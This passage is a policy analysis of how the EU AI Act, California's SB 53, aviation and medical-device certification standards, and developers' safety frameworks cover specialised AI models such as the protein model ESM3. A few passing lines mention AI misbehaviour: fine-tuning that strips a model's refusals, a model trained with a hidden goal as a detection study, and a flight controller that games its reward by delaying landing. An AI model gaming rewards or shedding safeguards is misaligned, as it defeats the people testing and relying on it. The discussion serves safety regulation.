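Hopkins's other reading relies on paragraph 20, which allows a model to be general-purpose without passing the test. The Commission associates generality with communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning, and Hopkins argues that ESM3 does all three within its field. It produces protein sequences, stores extensive biological knowledge, and connects a protein's sequence with its structure and function. Since paragraph 20 sets no minimum for compute, this argument could also apply to the open version, although Hopkins makes it for the largest version.

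Whether a model counts as general depends largely on how finely one divides tasks. The Commission seems to divide them coarsely when it excludes the music model. A musician might regard writing a melody, arranging it for a band and singing the words as separate skills, but the Commission treats them all as generating music. By the same standard, everything ESM3 does might count as protein modelling. Yet the Commission divides tasks more finely for image generators, which it includes because people can use pictures in many ways. People can use proteins in many ways too, for example as medicines, industrial enzymes or markers that make cells glow under a microscope.

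Hopkins also points out that biological models combine well. One model could produce a viral genome, and another could predict how severe a disease the virus would cause. This is a serious reason for concern, but a weaker argument that each model is general. Article 3(63) treats the ability to become part of other systems as a condition separate from generality, which would be redundant if meeting it were enough to show generality.

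Generality within biology seems the stronger of the two readings. It fits the purpose of paragraph 20 and doesn't require an unusual meaning for a common word. Its practical weakness is that somebody has to apply it to each model. A developer whose model fails the main test has little reason to look for an exception that would add to its duties, and the Commission may not examine the model unless somebody points it out. Hopkins therefore prefers general guidance for biological models over case-by-case decisions, which could treat similar models differently.

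### Why Annex XIII does not solve the problem

Even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, the immediate effect would be small. Its provider would take on the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. None of these requires anyone to check whether the model could help to design a pathogen. Only the duties for models with systemic risk require that check, and the largest version of ESM3 was trained with about a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk.

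To designate a model below that threshold, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data, and its types of input and output, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example. At first sight, that example seems to have been written for models like ESM3.

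But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models. A protein model therefore has to qualify as general-purpose before the Commission can consider that it works with biological sequences. The main reason to doubt that it qualifies is that it works only with those sequences.

The legislators' mention of biological sequences doesn't show that they expected any protein models to qualify as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take the example as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. But the example would also make sense for a large language model that can read and write DNA as well as English. Such a model would clearly be general, and its work with biological sequences would be a good reason to examine it more closely.

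Even if the Commission decided that ESM3 was general, it could designate the model only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 would compare poorly with the most advanced general-purpose models of any kind, because it can't do most of what they do. The case for designation is much better if the comparison is with the most advanced models in biology, at least for the largest version of ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale believed at its launch had been trained with more compute than any other biological model. The word "equivalent" might also allow the Commission to compare how much harm the models could do, which would make more sense for a safety rule.

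As the law stands, ESM3 is probably outside the rules on models. The Commission could try to bring it in without new legislation by interpreting generality broadly enough to include it and then designating it under Article 51. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy. The provider's new duties would begin when the Commission informed it of the decision, and after six months the provider could ask for a reassessment if it had new reasons. The Court of Justice might reject the broad interpretation, since the guidelines do not bind it. Any decision would also come after people had already downloaded the open version.

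### California's definition

California's SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines more briefly than the EU does. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition doesn't list types of output, so it doesn't matter whether a protein sequence counts as language. But it leaves unclear whether breadth within one field is enough. ESM3, for example, was trained on billions of proteins from across the natural world, a dataset that is broad within biology but narrow by most other standards.

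The Californian definition also gives more weight to what the developer intended. A company could argue that it designed a model for a single purpose, even if users later found many others. That argument would be much weaker in the EU, where Article 3(63) concerns the generality a model displays and the tasks it can do. For biological models the difference is theoretical for now, because the largest version of ESM3 used about a hundredth of California's compute threshold.

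### The argument for sparing specialised models

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, gave the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons two good reasons for treating general models more strictly, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca. He thought that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused, and that the harm they could cause was the most uncertain. A safety tester can list most of what a weather model might do wrong, but nobody can do this for a model that answers questions on any subject.

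Bengio also argued that more oversight of general models would give developers a reason to choose specialised ones. Most users in business, science and medicine want a system that is good at one kind of question. Developers can build such a system from the start, or take a large language model and specialise it until it contains knowledge of only the relevant subject, which makes it "much more innocuous". A hospital that wants help with reading scans, for example, would get a model that contains no information about nerve agents for anyone to extract.

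The argument for exempting specialised models is strong in most cases. If the developer of a weather model had to test for weapons knowledge, its duties would be the same as for a general model, and it would have less reason to build a specialised one. The exemption also keeps costs down for the universities and small companies that build many of these models.

However, the argument assumes that a specialised model's subject is harmless. A model that knows only about scans is safer than a chatbot because it lacks dangerous knowledge, but a protein model may know only the things that worry biosecurity experts. Hopkins distinguishes between language models, which might help more people to attempt a biological attack, and biological models, which might make an attack more destructive. How far current models can do either is disputed, but if they can, specialising in biology doesn't reduce the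 danger in the way Bengio describes.

The output test also gives developers of biological models an odd incentive to leave out text generation. If EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 to explain its designs in English, the model would generate text, pass both parts of the Commission's test and probably count as general-purpose. If the company left this feature out, a user could still ask an ordinary chatbot to write the prompts for ESM3 and explain the results. The user would have much the same abilities, but only the chatbot's provider would have duties under the Act's rules on models.

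## Exemptions for research, open release and modified versions

A model that meets every compute and generality criterion can still be exempt because of its purpose or how its developer released it. The EU AI Act has exemptions for science, defence, open-source release and some internal use. Most people who modify someone else's model also do not take on the duties of a provider.

### Models built for scientific research

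Article 2(6) of the Act exempts an AI system or model, along with its output, if its developer "specifically" built it and put it to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any model before its release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both exemptions remain in the 2026 amended text, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* justifies them on the grounds that the Act should respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

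A university that trains a large language model only to study how such models represent grammar, and lets only its own researchers use it, has no duties under the Act, even if training took 10^24 FLOP. Without the exemption, it might have to write documentation for companies that will never build on the model. The position paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) calls such duties a potential obstacle to science and argues that they could apply to researchers far more often than the AI community realises.

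The words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption narrow. A commercial chatbot isn't exempt when a chemist uses it only for research, because its developer built it for other purposes too. Under Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, other systems remain covered by the Act even when people use them for research. The recital separately exempts "product-oriented" research, but only until somebody releases the resulting system or puts it to use.

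The EU AI Act doesn't define scientific research or product research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to have a hidden goal so that researchers can learn to detect such goals would be scientific research, while finding ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would be product research.

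The comparison is more useful for purpose than for scale. As Pistillo acknowledges, some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and the definition of scientific research in EU data protection law is broad enough to include privately funded work. Even purpose is an imperfect guide, because a general discovery about training can end up in a company's next product.

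### When a university publishes its model

The research exemption is weakest when a university publishes a model's weights, because the university can't know how people will use them. Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo quotes, argued in 2023 that research is probably not the sole purpose of a public release. The European Commission also lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, the step that makes a developer a provider.

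A university could reasonably argue that it isn't making a model available on the market when it publishes the weights so that other scientists can check a paper's results. Article 3(10) of the EU AI Act limits that term to supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a model for free can still count, but publishing weights for this purpose doesn't seem very commercial.

A research-only licence supports the university's claim that research was the sole purpose, but it disqualifies the model from the Act's separate exemption for open-source models, because the Commission doesn't count such licences as open source. A licence that allows any use doesn't disqualify the model from that exemption, but it weakens the university's claim. The research exemption probably still applies if the university shares the weights only with other researchers, and probably doesn't if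 anyone can download them for any purpose. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published any.

For biology, this uncertainty makes little difference now. Universities develop many of the published biological models, but a typical model does not meet the Commission's compute and output criteria anyway. The exemption would matter much more if lawmakers extended the Act to biological models, because a university could then claim that its model was still exempt. Such an exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds once the weights were public, because a malicious user can do the same things with a protein model whether its developer wanted to cure a disease or sell a product.

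### Military and national security use

The Act doesn't cover the supply or use of AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. For example, software used only to identify military targets in drone footage is exempt. If its maker also sells it to the police to find suspects in a crowd, the Act applies to the police's use.

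The reason is mainly constitutional. National security is the responsibility of the member states, and under Article 2 the Act does not affect their powers over it. The Act therefore imposes no tests on some of the systems whose mistakes are most likely to kill people. Whether anyone tests them depends on national rules and the armed forces.

This exemption mentions only systems, whereas the research exemption mentions both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both businesses and an army therefore keeps its duties for the model, even though the army's targeting system is exempt. It is less clear whether a contractor that builds a model only for the army has the same duties. The contractor could argue that the model was never on the ordinary market or that national security is outside EU law.

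### Open-source models

According to the European Commission, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) may exempt the provider of an open-source general-purpose model from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because open weights reveal little about either.

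To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to obtain separate permission, but it allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. The provider can't charge for the model. Offering it only on a website that shows paid advertisements counts as charging, but selling optional technical support doesn't. Many models whose weights anyone can download therefore don't count as open source under the Act.

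The Act's recitals give two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and innovation, and publishing the weights and other information already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is for. The second reason is only partly convincing, because the technical documentation includes the results of the provider's own evaluations, which the weights don't contain. Without those results, a regulator would have to test the model itself or find someone else to do it.

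Still, the exemption weakens safety less than it may seem to. An open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, is below the threshold for systemic risk. The exemption removes paperwork for its provider but removes no duty to test for dangerous capabilities, because the provider of a closed model of the same size wouldn't have that duty either.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act and would lose the exemption. Its provider would then have the documentation duties as well as the strictest safety duties. This is a sensible place to end the exemption, because openness can partly replace documentation but doesn't make a model safer.

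A separate exemption covers open-source systems rather than models. It doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI) or to anything the Act prohibits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. According to Mayer Brown, providers must comply by 2 December 2026.

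An open-source image generator can therefore break the new prohibition, but its provider's responsibility is limited. Under the regulation's recitals, safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". If someone retrains the generator to remove its safeguards, the original provider might not be responsible. The person who then uses it to make such images would still break the law.

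### Modified versions

Developers often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes as an indication of such a change that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

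Suppose the original model has 50 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit for modifications is 10^24 FLOP. To exceed it, another company would have to train the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens. If it fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand novels, it would use 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of the limit.

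The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be easier to exceed when modifying a large model than a small one. But developers often keep their training compute secret. Under the Commission's fallback, people who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant threshold in the rules. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

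| Compute used to train the original (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows this figure | Limit if the modifier can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3 × 10^25, with systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In these examples, the limit is 3 to 30 times lower when the figure is unknown. The example fine-tuning run would still be about a thousand times too small to count.

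The rule spares a great many people from legal work. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own letters doesn't have to take on the duties of the model's developer. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking, since developers may later use more compute for modifications.

The drawback is that a small amount of training can greatly change how safely a model behaves. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training, using far less data than they used for the rest. Further training can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes by accident, when somebody only wanted to improve the model at an unrelated task. The one-third rule, like other compute thresholds, does not depend on what the training taught the model.

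The European Commission justifies the limit partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the Commission expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is reasonable when the modification removes the model's refusals. Any company that publishes weights should expect this, and before release it could test a version of its model without refusals.

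But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess that risk. In the example, the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer does not have to. Even a company that modified the model enough to exceed the limit would only have to document its changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. Lowering the one-third limit would therefore require more documentation for models of this size, but not safety tests.

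The one-third limit matters much more for models with systemic risk, because a company that exceeds it takes on all the strictest duties. It also leaves a possible gap when the original model is just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 10^24 more. The Commission counts the original compute towards the new model's total, which is therefore 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and above the threshold. But the second company used only about a ninth of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule, and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. Read literally, the guidelines don't require either company to notify the Commission. The Commission could still treat the second company as the provider, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the underlying test is whether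 the model changed significantly.

### Models used only inside a company

Providers of general-purpose models take on duties when they place a model on the EU market, so a company that keeps its model to itself may have none. The European Commission interprets placing on the market broadly, to include offering a model for download, through a cloud service or inside an app. It also counts internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU.

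A company that sorts job applications with its own unreleased language model, for example, becomes a provider because it affects the applicants' rights. It probably doesn't become one if it uses the model only to search old meeting notes. The reason for exempting such use is that most of a provider's basic duties exist to inform outsiders, and no outsider depends on this model.

The argument is weaker for the most capable models. Pistillo notes that companies often use these models internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. One internal use is to help build better models. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models, has made the company's data centres and the training of Gemini more efficient. If AI systems take over more of this work, a mistake or a hidden flaw in an unreleased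 model could affect later models that many people use.

It is unclear whether the Act covers this kind of use. The use could count as essential for providing a product, since the next model is the product. Pistillo also proposes that the Act could apply because a model needs access to code, computers and other tools to do research, and adding these makes it part of an AI system. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU, and Recital 97 then treats the company's own model inside that system as being on the market.

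This argument may be too broad. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Companies almost always use a model through a larger system, so if every such system put the model on the market, the exemption would cover almost nothing. The argument also depends on the system being used in the EU, and a company could run the system entirely in California. The Act can apply to a foreign company's AI system if people use its output in the EU, but that provision doesn't mention models.

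The gap is narrower for a model with systemic risk that its provider later releases, because the provider has to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, including during development. A company that never intends to release a model has a better argument that these duties don't apply.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, as Pistillo notes. Developers must explain how they do this in their published safety frameworks. The law therefore applies to models the public may never see, and it avoids the question of what counts as a market. For the companies it covers, this is clearer than the EU's approach.

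The requirement applies only to frontier models, so it doesn't help with specialised ones. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor that isn't general-purpose but is used internally at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. A drug company could build a far more capable protein model and keep it in-house without taking on any duties under either law's rules on models.

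## Product safety standards that assume one way of learning

A drug company can use an unreleased protein model in-house without approval, but an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before building a machine-learning model into an airliner's equipment. Medical devices often need approval too. The standards used in these approvals often sort AI by how it learns, and the aviation standards mostly assume a model that was trained on a fixed dataset and stopped learning before approval.

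### From requirement to test

Engineers seeking approval for aircraft software must document what the software has to do, link its behaviour to those requirements and test each one, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. They also test the software under abnormal conditions, such as failed equipment and invalid inputs.

Suppose an alarm must sound when an aircraft strays more than 300 feet from its chosen altitude. A programmer writes a line of code that compares two numbers. A reviewer can point to that line, and a tester can try 299 feet and 301 feet. Since the software doesn't change, the test result still holds for every aircraft that carries it.

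SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint committee on machine learning. Its presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that a machine develops the detailed design of a learned model, so engineers can't trace that design directly to what the system is supposed to do. A reviewer can't point to the line of code that meets a requirement, so tests have to supply more of the evidence.

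The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". In its guidance on machine learning, EASA expects a developer to define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the weather and the range of distances. The developer then has to show that its data represent those conditions and that the model performs well on data it wasn't trained on.

### A runway detector and a controller that learns in flight

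One of EASA's example applications is a camera system that guides landings. Suppose a simple version has to find the runway in more than 99.99% of images taken by day, in clear weather and within 3 kilometres of the runway. The developer trains it on labelled photographs, freezes its parameters and tests it on new images taken in those conditions.

If the detector missed a share p of images, the chance of no misses in n independent images would be (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 images. A detector that finds the runway in all 30,000 therefore meets the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. In practice the developer would need more images, because successive frames from one landing look alike. The argument stays valid because the detector in the aircraft is the one that passed the test.

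Suppose a second model moves the aircraft's control surfaces and keeps learning in flight, where it is rewarded for holding course smoothly. It completes 30,000 simulated flights without a dangerous error. Its first real flight through turbulence then changes its parameters, and nobody has tested the new ones. A fleet of a thousand aircraft would soon have a thousand different controllers. The manufacturer would also struggle to list the situations to test, because the controller's actions partly determine which situations it faces.

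Freezing the controller after training would solve the first of these problems. Once frozen, a model trained by reinforcement learning is as fixed as the runway detector, so a standard can ban learning in use without excluding reinforcement learning altogether. Evidence that the controller works would still be hard to get. A tester can mark each of the detector's answers right or wrong, because a photograph either shows a runway or doesn't, but nobody has a list of right answers for steering through a gust. A high reward can also be misleading, because a controller rewarded for gentle touchdowns might learn to put off landing.

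A language model can also be frozen, but its users can type almost anything, so it is hard to see what a representative sample of all possible questions would be. The developer of a runway detector, by contrast, can photograph runways in every kind of weather the detector is meant for.

Testing alone also can't show that the most critical functions are safe enough. For large airliners, regulators conventionally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Ordinary software can't be tested for that long either, so its developers rely on careful design and on tracing code to requirements. Developers of a learned model have much less of that kind of evidence.

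### What the aviation documents cover

Aviation engineers grade software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper, sets the levels EASA will accept according to how a model learns. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below. It will accept unsupervised learning only at level D, because some of the methods for showing that such a model will perform well on new data are less mature. The guidance doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that keep learning after approval, and it leaves language models to later issues.

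The guidance can exclude a model because of its assurance level as well as its learning method. A runway detector that only helps a pilot who can see the runway might be at level C. If the same detector guided automatic landings in fog, failing to detect the runway could be catastrophic, and the guidance would not cover it, even though it was trained with supervised learning and then frozen.

The planned SAE and EUROCAE standard is narrower than EASA's approach in most respects. The 2025 draft covers only supervised models that don't change in use, and only for functions up to criticality level C. A typical language model wouldn't qualify, since it learns first from unlabelled text and later by reinforcement. For air traffic control software, though, the draft allows functions one level more critical than EASA initially accepts.

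SAE International and EUROCAE set up their committee in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot on the draft, and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A second edition of the standard is to add reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to report by June 2027 on what the standard lacks for that purpose.

In November 2025 EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a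 second proposal has to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA has updated its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit knowledge) and automation with no human present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposal's opening chapters, reports that the proposal also covers language models but strictly limits how critical their function can be.

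| Document | Status | Ways of learning and models covered | Left out for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance, March 2024 | Supervised (level C or below), unsupervised (level D) | Reinforcement learning, learning in use, language models |
| ARP6983/ED-324, issue 1 | Draft, due December 2026 | Supervised (level C or below) | All other ways of learning, and learning in use |
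| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, not yet adopted | Supervised, unsupervised | Reinforcement learning, generative AI |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models | Artificial general intelligence |

The last entry in the table is almost the reverse of the AI Act, whose rules on models apply to those that can do a wide range of tasks. In aviation, that breadth makes approval harder because the developer has to state the conditions in which the system will work. As mefby describes it, Issue 03 covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and EASA regards artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any task, as beyond what anyone can certify at present. A language model can be covered if it has a specific job.

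### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan describing the intended changes and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version.

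Suppose a program finds fractures in X-ray images. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners if each new version finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a test set. A version that passes can go to hospitals. To make the program find tumours as well, the manufacturer must submit a new application, because that change isn't in the plan.

This restores the link between requirement and test while allowing the model to change. The requirement stays the same, and the manufacturer repeats the test for each version. In effect, the FDA approves both the first version and a procedure for making new ones.

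The same idea could in principle cover a device that keeps learning while doctors use it. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Draft Predetermined Change Control Plan for Machine-Learning-Enabled Device Software Functions* reports that the FDA's 2023 draft dealt with changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance what may change and how the software checks each update before using it. That is demanding for a device that adapts to each hospital. The National Law Review describes AI software's ability to modify itself as the FDA's main difficulty in regulating it.

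Frequent updates also weaken the test. Suppose a version below the required standard has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the device produces 20 such versions and tests each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If it reuses the same images instead, it may gradually become good at those images in particular. A plan for nightly updates would therefore need a stricter test than one for yearly updates.

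Generative models are harder to fit into the guidance, although its title refers to all "AI-enabled device software functions", however they learn. A program that drafts radiology reports can describe one fracture in many ways, and can also describe a fracture that isn't there. Even if the manufacturer never changed the program, somebody would have to decide what counts as a correct report and then check a great many reports. A change plan doesn't help, because it depends on having a good test for the first version. Both steps are easier for a model that drafts only chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to sign than for one that answers any medical question.

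### Cars and machinery

ISO/PAS 8800, the main AI document for road vehicles, sorts models by how they learn less strictly than the aviation documents do. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement to issue than a full standard does. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

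The specification helps a manufacturer argue, with evidence, that an AI system creates no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning and covers the principles of classes that ISO calls "established and well-understood", not the details of particular methods. A camera model that learned to recognise pedestrians from labelled images clearly belongs to such a class, but a car that keeps learning from its owner's driving probably doesn't. The scope statement doesn't explicitly exclude such a car, but its manufacturer would get less help in making the argument.

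For industrial equipment, the relevant field is functional safety, which concerns protective functions that must work when needed, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in this field from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divides its subject by what the AI is used for rather than how it learned (ISO/IEC, 2024). AI can carry out the safety function itself, control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, or help engineers design safety functions.

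Pairing a learned model with a conventional safety function is the most useful arrangement for methods that are hard to certify. Suppose a learned model controls a packing machine and adjusts itself every day, while an ordinary sensor cuts the power whenever someone reaches past a barrier. For this hazard, the sensor and switch are the parts that need testing, and the test remains valid however the model changes. But the arrangement requires a safe state to fall back on. A packing machine can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its backup has to be able to fly it.

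The technical report gives information and good practice but has no mandatory requirements, as the testing company Nemko points out. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should be more demanding, since its first part is titled "Requirements". It was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

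### What happens to the excluded methods

EASA observes that high safety standards push some applicants towards AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, though most applications it receives still use machine learning. Written rules are easier to inspect than learned parameters, but Issue 02 didn't cover these knowledge-based systems either.

Others give the AI an advisory role, which usually lowers the level of evidence it needs because a person can catch its mistakes. At EASA's conference in September 2026, Kairós Aeroespacial showed a system that helps a flight crew organise information and compare options. AVweb reports that the company told visitors "the pilot remains the decision-maker". An advisory role protects passengers only if the pilot really does decide. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust such systems too much and that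 placing a human in the loop isn't enough. If a crew accepted nearly every suggestion, the software's mistakes would affect the aircraft almost as often as if the software were in control.

A developer can also make its case directly to the regulator. For a single certification project, EASA can use a Certification Review Item, a document setting out how the applicant should handle an unusual issue. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA was working on several AI projects and early in 2026 might certify a system that detects other aircraft. This route is slower and less predictable than following a standard, and it favours companies that can afford long discussions with a regulator, but it lets the regulator learn about a method before writing general rules for it.

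Engineers can also use excluded methods to develop an aircraft without installing them on board. EASA considers that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Engineers could therefore use a language model to draft an aircraft's code, even if the model itself weren't allowed on board, as long as they checked the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's.

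### When exclusion means prohibition

The best defence of these narrow standards is that the product still needs approval, so a method they leave out usually isn't approved yet. A company whose controller learns in flight can't install it in an airliner just because EASA's guidance doesn't cover it. The company has to wait, persuade EASA in some other way or change the design. The laws on models, by contrast, impose no duty where they leave a model out, so EvolutionaryScale needs nobody's approval under the AI Act to release another version of ESM3 that falls outside the Act's rules on models.

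The two arrangements give developers different incentives. An aircraft supplier that wants to use reinforcement learning has a reason to produce evidence about the method's safety and to join the committees that write the next standard. The developer of an excluded protein model gets no legal benefit from producing safety evidence.

Prohibiting systems by default can also do harm, because it can keep out a system that would save lives. A learned warning system might prevent ten accidents and cause one, and certification has traditionally concentrated on the one it might cause. According to mefby, Issue 03 would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure could be most catastrophic. Aviation is already very safe, so caution about new methods probably does less harm there than in a field where the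 existing equipment or practice kills many people.

The defence is also weaker where products don't need a regulator's approval before sale. In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a car can go on sale even if it uses a method that ISO/PAS 8800 barely covers. Recalls and lawsuits may follow, but only after something has gone wrong.

The defence also does not cover a model that never becomes part of a regulated product. A new medicine designed with a protein model has to go through clinical trials, which test the medicine and not the model. Someone who used the same model to design a toxin would not apply for approval, so a regulator could not stop them by refusing it.

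## Developers' own safety frameworks and their techniques

A company can apply its own safety policy to any model it builds, including one that no law covers. Google DeepMind, for example, could test AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure predictor, as thoroughly as its Gemini language models without waiting for the European Commission to decide which models count as general-purpose. But the published policies concentrate on language models, and several of their techniques work only on models that take in or produce language.

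### Which models the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two frameworks with different scope rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, so it covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment, regardless of compute, that has a "plausible chance" of reaching one of the framework's capability thresholds, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risks.

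If OpenAI trained a protein model with 10^24 FLOP, the first framework wouldn't cover it, because the model would be far below California's threshold and probably wouldn't count as general-purpose in the EU. The second would cover it if OpenAI thought the model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. For specialised models, the second framework's scope rule is better than any in the laws, because it depends on what a model can do. It also covers unexpectedly capable distilled models, which compute thresholds can miss.

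The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that somebody at the company has to suspect a model before testing it. Its examples of covered deployments include frontier models such as o1 and o3, and agents that substantially extend what AI can do, but no specialised science model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. The rule may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model neared its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because the revision is a response to a cybersecurity risk, it may not affect protein models much.

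Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the broadest wording. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models, whatever their size, generality or output. The report has to include internal models only if their risks from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) or automated research could significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic would therefore have to report on a biology model that it released, but perhaps not on one that it kept for its own scientists. For now, covering other kinds of model adds little to Anthropic's obligations, because its products are versions of Claude, a language model.

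Google DeepMind makes both general-purpose and biological models, so the scope of its policy matters more. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". The term "frontier model" normally refers to the most capable general models, though AlphaFold 3 could be called one in structure prediction. The company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* describes the aim as keeping its most advanced models reliable, thoroughly tested and "aligned with human values", which would be an odd aim for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind probably wrote the framework with Gemini in mind, but it may still assess its biological models in some other way.

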